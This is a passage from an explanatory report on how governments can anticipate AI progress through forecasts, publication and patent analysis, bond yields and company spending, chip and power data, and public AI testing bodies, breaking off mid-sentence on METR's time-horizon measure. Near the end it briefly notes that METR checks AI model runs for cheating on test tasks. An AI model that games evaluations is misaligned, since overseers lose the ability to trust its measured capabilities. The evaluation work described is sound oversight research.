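A forecast can be inaccurate and still lead a government to the right decision. AI Digest's respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were during 2025. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

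The worst of these forecasts was the 30% for weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI could really help people with only basic training, and Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had made a similar mistake in an earlier study. But by the formula for false alarms and misses, a 30% chance justifies preparing if being caught unprepared would be more than 2.3 times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. That is surely true of a biological attack, so a health ministry that believed the forecast would still have prepared.

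The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal in mathematics. At that probability, preparing would have been justified only if a miss were more than 42 times as bad as a false alarm, so almost no office that relied on the forecast would have prepared.

An accurate forecast can also be of little use. AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but no finance ministry policy depends on those scores. A finance ministry would care about AI companies' revenue, which the respondents underestimated by nearly half.

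How much a timing error matters depends on how long a government needs to respond. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid advance that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. On either timeline, an agency that needs three years to recruit and vet specialists would have had to start in 2024, before the scenario was published. The difference would matter more to a finance ministry deciding which year's budget should pay for retraining.

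## What can publication and patent data reveal?

Crowds and experts can only forecast from what they have heard. Governments can use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, citations and authors, to follow a field without relying on anyone's opinion of it. AI researchers often post papers online before a journal reviews them, so the evidence can be fairly recent. But there are far too many papers for officials to read, and a count of papers doesn't show which ones matter.

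### From papers to a map of research

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, runs a free online Map of Science. It divides the world's research into nearly 92,000 research clusters, groups of papers linked by citations and each treated as one line of research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project responsible for the map, explains in its *Documentation* how staff build it.

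They first collect records of more than 287 million articles and remove duplicates, because the same paper may appear in several databases under slightly different titles. For an earlier version of the map, *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney et al., 2021) treated two records as one paper if they matched on at least three of six details, such as title, year and authors' surnames.

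Software then links the papers. Until late 2025, CSET linked them only by citation, but papers on very different subjects could be grouped together because one cited another, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science*. CSET now also links papers with similar titles and abstracts.

Next, an algorithm called Leiden tries many ways of cutting the network into clusters and keeps the one with the highest modularity. This is the share of links that fall inside clusters, minus the share that would fall there by chance:

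*Q* = Σ [*l* / *m* − (*d* / 2*m*)²].

Here *m* is the number of links in the network, *l* is the number inside a cluster, *d* is the number of link ends attached to that cluster's papers, and Σ adds up the results for all clusters. Suppose three papers on translation all link to each other, three papers on computer vision do the same, and one citation connects the two groups, making seven links in total. Two separate clusters give 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36, while a single cluster of all six papers gives 0, so the algorithm separates translation from vision.

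The Leiden algorithm is partly random, so CSET runs it five times and ignores links between papers that share a cluster in fewer than three runs. It also moves papers from clusters of fewer than 50 into larger clusters. A language model then writes a title and a one-sentence summary for each cluster, and CSET ranks the clusters by how fast they grew over the past three years.

CSET adds new papers roughly every month, but it last redrew the clusters in summer 2025. A line of research that began after that has no cluster of its own, so its papers go into older clusters.

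### FUSE and a standard for accuracy

US intelligence agencies wanted software that would automatically pick out emerging technologies from papers and patents. In 2011 IARPA, which also ran the forecasting tournament, began a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). IARPA's hypothesis was that emerging technologies leave "discernible traces" in public papers and patents.

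The programme's aims changed. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* described an early plan for a system that would nominate groups of related documents in English and at least two other languages. The later description has the system ranking technical terms in English and Chinese and giving analysts the evidence for each. One team, led by the defence company BAE Systems, included three universities, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers* (2012).

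FUSE's hardest problem was deciding what counted as success. The programme first tried comparing the software's rankings with experts' opinions, then with how often people later used each term. After consulting potential users, it settled on a minimum standard. At least 33% of the terms on the system's list should become prominent (precision), and the list should include at least 50% of all the terms that did (recall). This account comes from *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020). Murdick was FUSE's first manager.

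A measure from weather forecasting, the Critical Success Index (CSI), combines the two. It divides the number of correct alarms by the total number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. If precision is *P* and recall is *R*, then

1 / CSI = 1 / *P* + 1 / *R* − 1.

FUSE's standard gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the CSI is 1/4, or 25%. Klavans and colleagues say three-day forecasts of extreme weather often score somewhat lower.

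FUSE ended in 2017. IARPA does not appear to have published an evaluation of the whole programme, so outsiders can't tell how often its systems met the standard. Some of the work continued in ForeST, a programme in which IARPA used signs from papers and patents to write questions for crowds of forecasters.

### Predicting which clusters will grow

Klavans and colleagues applied FUSE's standard to research clusters. They defined exceptional growth as an increase of more than 8% a year in a cluster's share of all publications, measured from its highest share so far. For example, suppose a cluster reaches its highest share with 100 of the year's 2.5 million papers, and three years later has 150 of 3 million. Its output has grown by 50%, but its share has grown by only 25%, or 7.7% a year, which is just below the 8% threshold.

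The forecast uses four measures: how recently a cluster of papers peaked, how new its papers are, whether its authors have begun citing newer work, and how many of its papers appear in leading journals. These measures mostly capture momentum. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18% of those then at their peak went on to exceptional growth, compared with 0.03% of those that had peaked more than five years earlier.

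For computing, the method worked well on past data. It flagged about 260 of 3,261 clusters in 2014, and 111 of those flagged had grown exceptionally by 2017. The successes included software-defined networks and the internet of things. In law, politics and economics, only about 20% of the flagged clusters grew exceptionally.

These results can make the method look better than it would in real use, because the researchers set the number of alarms at 1.5 times the number of clusters that actually surged. Nobody could have known that number in 2014. A real forecaster who expected too many surges would have raised more false alarms.

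CSET put a version of this method into its map. The table compares its record with earlier tests.

| Forecasts | Precision | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| FUSE's minimum standard | 33% | 25% |
| Klavans and colleagues, computing, 2014–2017 | 43% | 35% |
| Rahkovsky and colleagues, tests on past data, all fields | about 29% | 17% |
| CSET's map in use | about 10% | at most 10% |

The 29% estimate assumes that Rahkovsky and colleagues flagged as many clusters as later surged. Their average CSI on AI clusters was 19%, but it ranged from 8% to 43%. This was mainly because chance in the clustering changed which papers were grouped together, so a ministry could have received a good or a poor forecast from the same papers.

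The last row comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. In the data CSET later used to build a replacement model, fewer than 9% of clusters surged. If the share was close to 9% among the clusters the old model covered, picking clusters at random would have been almost as accurate as using the model.

CSET has switched to a neural network that uses 141 measures, and reports large gains in predictive power. It tested the network on clusters left out of the training data but from the same years, 2015 to 2022, so the test doesn't show how well the network would predict a new period, such as one in which AI companies stop publishing. Its forecasts from data up to the end of 2025 cover 2026 to 2028, so they can't be fully checked until 2029.

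### Detecting bursts of new words

A new term can spread before the papers that use it form a cluster. Researchers usually find such terms with an algorithm that Jon Kleinberg published in 2003, and *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) lists many methods that build on it. The algorithm takes dated text, such as titles and abstracts. Its output is a table of terms with the start, end and strength of each burst in their use, as *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) explains.

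For each year, the algorithm compares two explanations of how often a term appears, its usual rate and a higher burst rate. A penalty for switching to the higher rate stops one odd year from counting as a burst. Suppose a term usually appears in 1% of papers, the burst rate is 2%, and 18 of this year's 1,000 papers use it. The evidence for a burst is

18 × ln(0.02 / 0.01) + 982 × ln(0.98 / 0.99) ≈ 2.5.

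With 20 years of data and a common setting, the penalty is ln 20, or about 3.0. One such year does not exceed it, but two in a row give 5.0 and count as a burst. Monthly data could reveal a burst sooner, though the smaller counts would be noisier.

In 2020, Tattershall and colleagues applied a related method to 2.6 million computer science records from 1988 to 2017. According to *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022), they found that "deep learning" and "word embeddings" were still rising at the end of the period, while "Java" and "e-commerce" had peaked. Their software predicted with 80% accuracy whether a term would rise or fall. How good that is depends on how many terms fell. If 75% did, predicting a fall every time would be almost as accurate.

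Burst detection also works better for distinctive terms, such as "deep learning", than for words with other common meanings. An analyst searching for "transformer" would have found papers on electrical equipment.

### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

Many discoveries combine ideas that nobody has put together before. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022, final version 2023), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues tried to predict such combinations in AI research. They built a network of over 64,000 concepts from more than 100,000 papers, linking any two concepts that appeared in the same paper.

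They turned the problem into a contest called Science4Cast. Entrants received the network as it stood in 2017 and had to predict which unlinked concepts would be linked by 2020 (*A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers*, 2022). Entrants could practise on the changes between 2014 and 2017.

A simple approach counts the neighbours that two concepts share. A refinement called the Adamic–Adar score gives each shared neighbour a weight of 1 / ln(*k*), where *k* is its number of links. A specialised concept with 10 links adds 0.43 to the score, but a general one with 10,000 links, such as "neural network", adds only 0.11. Krenn and colleagues found that the best entries relied on carefully chosen measures of this kind rather than measures that a neural network learned by itself.

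*Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) improves on this. The team, which included three researchers from armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, tested its method on quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. Given one pair of concepts that were later linked and one pair that were not, the method ranked the linked pair higher at least 95% of the time. The team put the figure for earlier models at about 90%.

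A method that scores 95% could still give an analyst mostly false leads. Krenn's network has about 2 billion possible pairs of concepts. If one unlinked pair in 1,000 forms a link, a method this good might catch 75% of the new links while wrongly flagging 5% of the other pairs. Only about one flagged pair in 70 would then form a link.

A new link between concepts is also far from being a breakthrough. Maillart and colleagues state that they predict a precursor, and many links in their data soon disappear. Gu and Krenn (2024) added citation data to predict which new pairs of concepts would lead to the most impactful research. But none of these methods can predict a link to a concept that isn't in the network yet.

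### The transformer paper

In June 2017, researchers at Google posted "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, ChatGPT and most other large language models. The researchers tested it mainly on translation.

The invented counts below show how its citations might have looked to a government analyst. They include a real delay, as Rahkovsky and colleagues allow 150 days for a new paper to appear in their data.

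| Time since publication | Papers citing it | Citing papers visible to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40 | 2 |
| 12 months | 300 | 60 |
| 24 months | 2,500 | 1,300 |

Suppose the analyst flags any AI paper with 100 visible citations. At this pace, the transformer paper would reach 100 citations in its ninth month, but the analyst would not see all of them until its fourteenth, around the end of July 2018. This would still be more than four years before ChatGPT, so delay was probably not the main obstacle. Other AI papers would also pass the threshold, and the analyst could not have known from citation counts alone which one would lead to software like ChatGPT.

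A rule based on clusters would probably have been slower. Under CSET's present method, a paper can't influence how the clusters are drawn until it is more than 1,000 days old. The transformer paper reached that age in March 2020. Until then it would have been assigned to an older cluster, perhaps one on translation. Even if the software had correctly flagged that cluster, officials would have thought the flag was about translation.

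Two forecasts from the time did not single out the technology behind ChatGPT. Klavans and colleagues listed the ten AI clusters most likely to surge after 2018, and none had a label that mentioned transformers. This is weak evidence that they missed the technology, because transformer papers may have been in the cluster labelled "word embedding". In 2020, Rahkovsky and colleagues predicted that 161 of 600 AI clusters would surge between May 2020 and May 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 161 were on computer vision and only 12% on language. One of the language clusters was labelled "text completion", which is essentially what ChatGPT does, but it was one label among many.

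CSET analysts Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) write in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions." They propose using the map's clusters to start a discussion among experts. In a trial, they began with the 40% of clusters that contained papers linked to the US Department of Defense. They kept the clusters in which the department's work was influential and other fields were drawing on it, aiming for 20 or fewer. AI researchers who knew the department then discussed what each cluster might lead to.

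In 2018, such a discussion might have picked out the transformer, because a specialist could have explained that the design would work on far more than translation. But a department that starts from its own papers, as in the trial, will tend to miss fields in which it does no research.

### What citations say about a country

Governments also use citations to compare countries. The Critical Technology Tracker, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), ranks countries by their share of highly cited papers in each technology. The usual objection is that highly cited papers do not measure capability, since a country could publish the best research on jet engines and still be unable to make them. An AI laboratory needs chips, electricity and engineers as well as ideas. The ranking is more useful as a sign of where expertise is growing, which may matter more in ten years than now.

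Rankings also depend on which papers a database includes. Klavans and colleagues found that China and the United States published roughly the same number of AI articles in Scopus, a large commercial database, but that other papers cited the Chinese articles much less. They suspect that part of the citation gap arises because Scopus covers little Chinese-language work. Rahkovsky and colleagues added a Chinese database, but could match only about half of its references to non-Chinese papers. Their citation data for Japanese documents were even less complete, with only 500,000 of 12.1 million documents having any visible citations or references.

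Counting papers can also mislead people about the pace of progress. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted S-shaped curves to the number of notable AI systems and checked the result against counts of AI papers. They concluded that the current wave of AI was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. Each curve has the form

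*A* / (1 + *e*^(−(*t* − *M*) / *W*)),

where *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the midpoint and *W* sets the pace. Well before the midpoint, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by 0.69*W* gives almost exactly the same curve. The data ended in 2023, so they are a shaky basis for placing the midpoint in 2024. Nor does a slower rise in the number of systems or papers mean that the best systems are improving more slowly. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic points the other way.

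### What patents add

A patent suggests that somebody expects an invention to be worth money. CSET's map therefore counts the patents that cite each cluster's papers, which can help officials distinguish research that companies are using from research that interests only academics. Klavans and colleagues found that US patents cited computing papers nearly ten times as often as papers in law, politics and economics. They also found that growth was generally easier to forecast in the fields that patents cited most, though they do not claim that one causes the other.

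Patents are a poor early warning because patent offices usually don't publish applications until 18 months after filing. Companies also file for reasons that have little to do with progress, such as blocking a competitor or having something to trade in a legal dispute. In AI, they may prefer to keep a training method secret, since a patent would disclose it. Patent counts can therefore rise because of legal fights and stay low even when companies are doing valuable work. Counting only patents that companies file in several countries, or keep paying to renew, removes some of the least serious filings.

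### Research that companies do not publish

All these methods work best when the leading laboratories publish, as they still did in 2018. Alphabet, Google's parent company, published the most papers in three of the ten AI clusters that Klavans and colleagues expected to grow most, and Microsoft published the most in one. Since then, the leading companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included the model's test scores but omitted its size, design and training details. Employees of the leading companies also publish less at the main AI conferences, which has weakened the AI Impacts survey.

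Outsiders can't easily tell how much research the companies withhold, because they can't count unpublished papers. A fall in the share of papers with an industry author, which CSET records for each cluster, would be an indirect sign of withholding. But that share would also fall if universities published more.

Withheld research could still appear on the map, but late. If a company kept a new method secret until it released a product, university researchers might then study the product and publish hundreds of papers about it. The cluster would grow quickly, and an official would get a growth alert about a product already on sale.

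Preprints, which researchers post before formal review, shorten the delay for work that companies choose to share. CSET's collection includes them, along with records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to software. Public repositories of code and AI models add evidence that citations can't provide, because government staff can download a model and test it. This would have helped with DeepSeek, which published both papers and models, but it doesn't help with a model that a company uses only internally.

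## What do financial markets and investment reveal?

A company that keeps its research secret still has to raise money, buy chips and find electricity, and investors who think it is making progress can trade on that belief. Prices also react within minutes, while papers and patents can take months to appear.

### When a price is also a forecast

Officials could work out from bond prices what investors expect from AI, if enough investors trade on their expectations. Suppose an investor is sure that AI will soon speed up economic growth and so raise interest rates. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, costs about $55 when the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is 2%, and about $23 when it is 5%. The investor can borrow such a bond, sell it for $55, and buy it back for $23 once other investors agree and the rate reaches 5%. Enough sales like this would push the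 price down today.

Officials can use the prices of shares and government bonds to anticipate an AI breakthrough only if people who understand AI progress control enough money to move those prices. Officials must also know which way a breakthrough would move prices, and be able to separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects them. Prediction markets mostly avoid these last two problems because their contracts name the event, but far less money is at stake in them than in shares and government bonds.

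*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) explains why AI companies' share prices are hard to interpret as a sign of a coming breakthrough. The company that makes the breakthrough may not be publicly traded, or a government may take its profits. If AI killed everyone, the shares would be worthless. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today.

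High prices for AI shares may even reflect fear of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) suggests that investors buy these shares as insurance against AI taking their livelihoods. AI agents generated all of the paper except its preface, and it offers a possible mechanism rather than evidence that investors behave this way.

### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues prefer to look at real interest rates on government bonds. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. In both cases there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

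*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the yearly growth in people's consumption, and *ρ* is their impatience, or how much less they value something only because it comes later. The last term, *σ*, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between years when interest rates change.

With *ρ* = 1% and *σ* = 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that either causes human extinction or makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Growth that fast would give a rate above 31%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% has the same effect as adding about five percentage points to *ρ*.

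The answer depends heavily on *σ*, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. With growth of 10%, the rate is 51% if *σ* is 0.2 and 6% if *σ* is 2.

To test the link, Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, using data from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate typically rose by about half a point. This supports the direction of the argument, but the effect is half as strong as in the example with *σ* = 1. Changes in growth forecasts also explained no more than 10% of the variation in rate changes.

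The evidence on extinction is less direct. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment let them expect longer lives. The study concerns individuals whose own prospects changed, and a whole society that feared extinction might behave differently.

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument online in January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

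### How large a chance would show up in interest rates?

Investors could think that transformative AI has a serious chance of arriving and still leave long-term interest rates almost unchanged. An inflation-linked bond is worthless to its owner if everyone is dead when it pays out, and nearly worthless if everyone already has all they want. Suppose investors give a probability *p* to one of these outcomes happening before a bond matures in *T* years. The bond's price then falls by at most the share *p*, and its yearly yield, or rate of return, rises by at most

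−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*.

| Chance of extinction or abundance before the bond matures | Largest rise in a 10-year yield | Largest rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

Interest rates can move by about one percentage point for reasons other than AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" that many estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about that much since 2020. They could not explain most of the rise with news about AI, government borrowing or central bank policy.

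Modest interest rates are therefore good evidence, if the theory is right, that investors are not confident of transformative AI within ten years, but they are poor evidence against a 10% chance. By the formula for misses and false alarms, a government may need to prepare at 10%, so modest rates should not reassure it much.

### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. The latest version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for weeks. If good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth, long-term interest rates should instead rise when a company releases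 an impressive model.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with yield changes around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Within 15 trading days either side of a release, falls this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. With 30 days either side, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

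They also used Metaculus to sort the releases by whether the crowd's forecast date for general AI moved earlier or later afterwards. The fall in yields was clear around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but there was no clear change around the 13 where it moved later. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI.

Taken literally, the standard theory implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Such a large drop is hard to believe after three years of striking AI progress. Investors might instead have come to think extinction or limitless abundance less likely. But their estimate of the yearly chance of either outcome would have had to fall by about 2.9 percentage points in total, so it must have started at least that high.

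The theory may be wrong about who gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI replaces most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Owners of shares and other risky assets collect the gains, while people who mainly hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so save more. Maresca had earlier argued in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) that a race to build up wealth before AI arrives would push interest rates up, so small changes in assumptions can evidently reverse the prediction.

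Another explanation is that faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make US government debt safer and let the government borrow more cheaply. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, favours this view. But Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt was safer.

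The type of model may matter too. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control and rose when they released models anyone could download.

Christensen and Rudebusch tracked four estimates of the long-run real rate in three-day windows around AI news. Between 2020 and 2025, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those windows, even though they rose over the period as a whole. This agrees with Andrews and Farboodi's finding but doesn't independently confirm it, because Christensen and Rudebusch followed Andrews and Farboodi in using model release dates.

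Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the long-run interest rate because companies will borrow to invest in it. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down prices and allow lower rates. A government can't use interest rates to gauge AI progress until economists settle which way AI news should push them.

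### Company spending as an implied forecast

A company that spends heavily on data centres must expect somebody to pay to use them. Sarma and colleagues consider such investment one of the more useful inputs to a forecast, calling it "informed bets by actors with skin in the game".

The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure (long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers), according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports the paper's estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. Amazon alone planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, and raised the plan to about $220 billion in July.

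A rough calculation turns this spending into a forecast. If the assets bought in 2026 last five years and investors want a 10% return, that year's spending has to bring in about $200 billion a year after running costs. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the money goes on warehouses and buildings that last much longer. Customers would still have to spend far more on computing than they do now.

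Wachter and Wachter estimate what the spending implies for the whole economy. In their model, AI productivity occasionally jumps. Each jump raises the return on extra data centres, so companies invest heavily in building more. Long-term growth in the model averages about 7% a year, and they estimate the total extra growth by 2030 at 5 to 58 percentage points.

Their model may also help explain why interest rates have not risen much. In it, the rate on safe loans rises by only about half a percentage point, whereas in the simple formula with *σ* = 1, raising growth from 2% to 7% would add five points. The rise is probably smaller in their model because growth is so uncertain that people keep saving as a precaution.

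The growth figures are weaker evidence than they look. The rise in spending indicates how big a productivity jump is, but not how likely another one is. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years, which produces scenarios in line with the industry's forecasts. An official who used the results to check those forecasts would partly be counting the same opinions twice.

Companies also spend because they fear their rivals. Suppose a company can build $100 billion of data centres that would earn $300 billion if demand for AI booms and nothing if it doesn't. Building makes sense if the company thinks a boom is at least 33% likely. But if the company would also lose $300 billion of existing business to rivals in a boom without the data centres, building makes sense at only 17%. An official who ignored this fear would conclude that the company thought a boom was at least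 33% likely, when its estimate might be as low as 17%. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he expects the industry to build too much because everyone is racing.

### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia makes the chips that most leading AI companies use, yet Andrews and Farboodi found that its share price hardly responded to the 30 American releases and responded late to DeepSeek.

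| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek previews a model that reasons through problems step by step, an early version of R1 |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V3 model with a technical report giving test scores close to those of leading American models |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with a paper on how it trained the model, and lets anyone download it |
| 24 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares end the week slightly higher than they began it |
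| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall by 17%, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion |

DeepSeek's December report had published the most alarming number a month before the shares fell. It put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip use at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and described how DeepSeek had used weaker chips more efficiently. An official who asked an AI researcher to read the report over the new year could have had a briefing ready weeks before the fall in shares.

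Investors seem to have reacted to attention as much as to new facts. Over the weekend before the fall, DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's US chart and the story spread well beyond specialists. If a public report took a month to affect the share that AI investors watch most closely, bond investors could easily be years late reacting to the prospect of faster growth. In March 2026, more than three years after publishing the argument with his colleagues, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

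The fall showed that investors had not allowed enough for the possibility that good models would need fewer chips, but not that DeepSeek had built its models for $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research or the cost of buying the chips.

It also did not show that US export controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls in 2022 and that the United States restricted a year later. V3 was therefore evidence of what Chinese engineers could do with chips they had bought before the United States closed that loophole.

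The fall in Nvidia's market value was wrong as a forecast of demand for chips. Cheaper AI can lead people to use so much more of it that companies need more chips in total. The five largest technology companies increased capital expenditure from about $226 billion in 2024 to $380 billion in 2025, and by the summer of 2025 Nvidia was worth more than before the fall.

### Chips, power, satellite images and job adverts

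Physical and hiring data are harder to interpret than share prices but depend less on investors' moods. Governments see some of these data before the public does.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Does a government see it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | How much computing power a country or company is adding | Yes, where exports need a licence, because the seller has to apply before shipping. Smuggled chips do not appear. |
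| Data-centre power | The size of a planned site, often years before it opens | Often, if grid operators or regulators share requests for connections. |
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment and new power lines | Sometimes. Spy satellites can show more detail, but private companies sell good images to anyone. |
| Job postings | Which skills a company wants, and where | No. Tax and visa records add detail that the public can't see, but usually later. |

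Customs officers, energy regulators and tax officials hold most of this information, and they may have no reason to share it with the people in government who study AI. The law often forbids tax officials from sharing details of individual companies.

An analyst who does get the data can estimate, for example, how many chips a site could run. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a 100-megawatt connection can power roughly 70,000 chips. But the connection request would look the same whether the company planned to train a new model or run an existing one for customers.

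## What does near-term monitoring of AI systems see?

A government can use chip orders and power connections to estimate how much computing power a company has, but finding out what the company's models can do requires testing them. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have each assigned some of this testing to a public body. Near-term monitoring depends on these bodies, a few independent testers, and reports of things going wrong.

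### Three public bodies

| | Legal basis | Access to models before release | Published output in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the science department, with no law of its own | Voluntary, by agreement with companies | Regular test results and trend reports |
| US centre for testing AI (CAISSI) | Part of the Commerce Department | Voluntary, by agreement with companies | Has stopped publishing its own test reports |
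| European Commission's AI Office | The EU's AI Act | No routine testing, but the Commission can demand documents and access | Mainly guidance for companies |

The UK founded its AI Security Institute in 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years, covering hacking, chemistry and biology among other subjects. Companies let the institute test some models before release, but a company that dislikes a result can refuse access next time. In May 2026 the institute agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart.

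The American body, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent director. One director had served for a few days in April and his successor for a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

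Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften the findings, while others hope the centre will gain influence and money. Unpublished reports can still reach officials, so the US government may know as much as before. But outsiders cannot check the tests, and allied governments may never learn the results.

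Some related work is still public. In October the centre's partner Scale AI, a company that makes tests for AI models, announced a test with 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. It tried the test on about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or describe the measures, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

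Congress requires some AI testing, but only inside the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), available in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires the defence department to assess its own major AI systems by January 2028. The same act creates a Pentagon committee on AI's future, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The compulsory tests cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so they can't give early notice of a new capability.

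The EU's AI Office has the firmest legal basis for monitoring. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ calculations, or after the company learns that it will. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the Act's most tightly regulated class. The alert must state the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The Commission can then demand documents and, if these are not enough, test the model.

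A qualified alert resembles an intelligence warning, because it goes directly to an office with the power to act. But the scientists have to suspect a problem before they can send one, and because they work outside the companies, they would seldom hear about a problem with an unreleased model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market.

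### From test results to a trend

A test result describes one model at one time. To see where capabilities are heading, governments need a measure that stays comparable as models improve. One of the best known is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate the time horizon.

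METR first pays people to attempt each task. These people have, on average, about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates of the time instead. METR then runs the AI model six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating.

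Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

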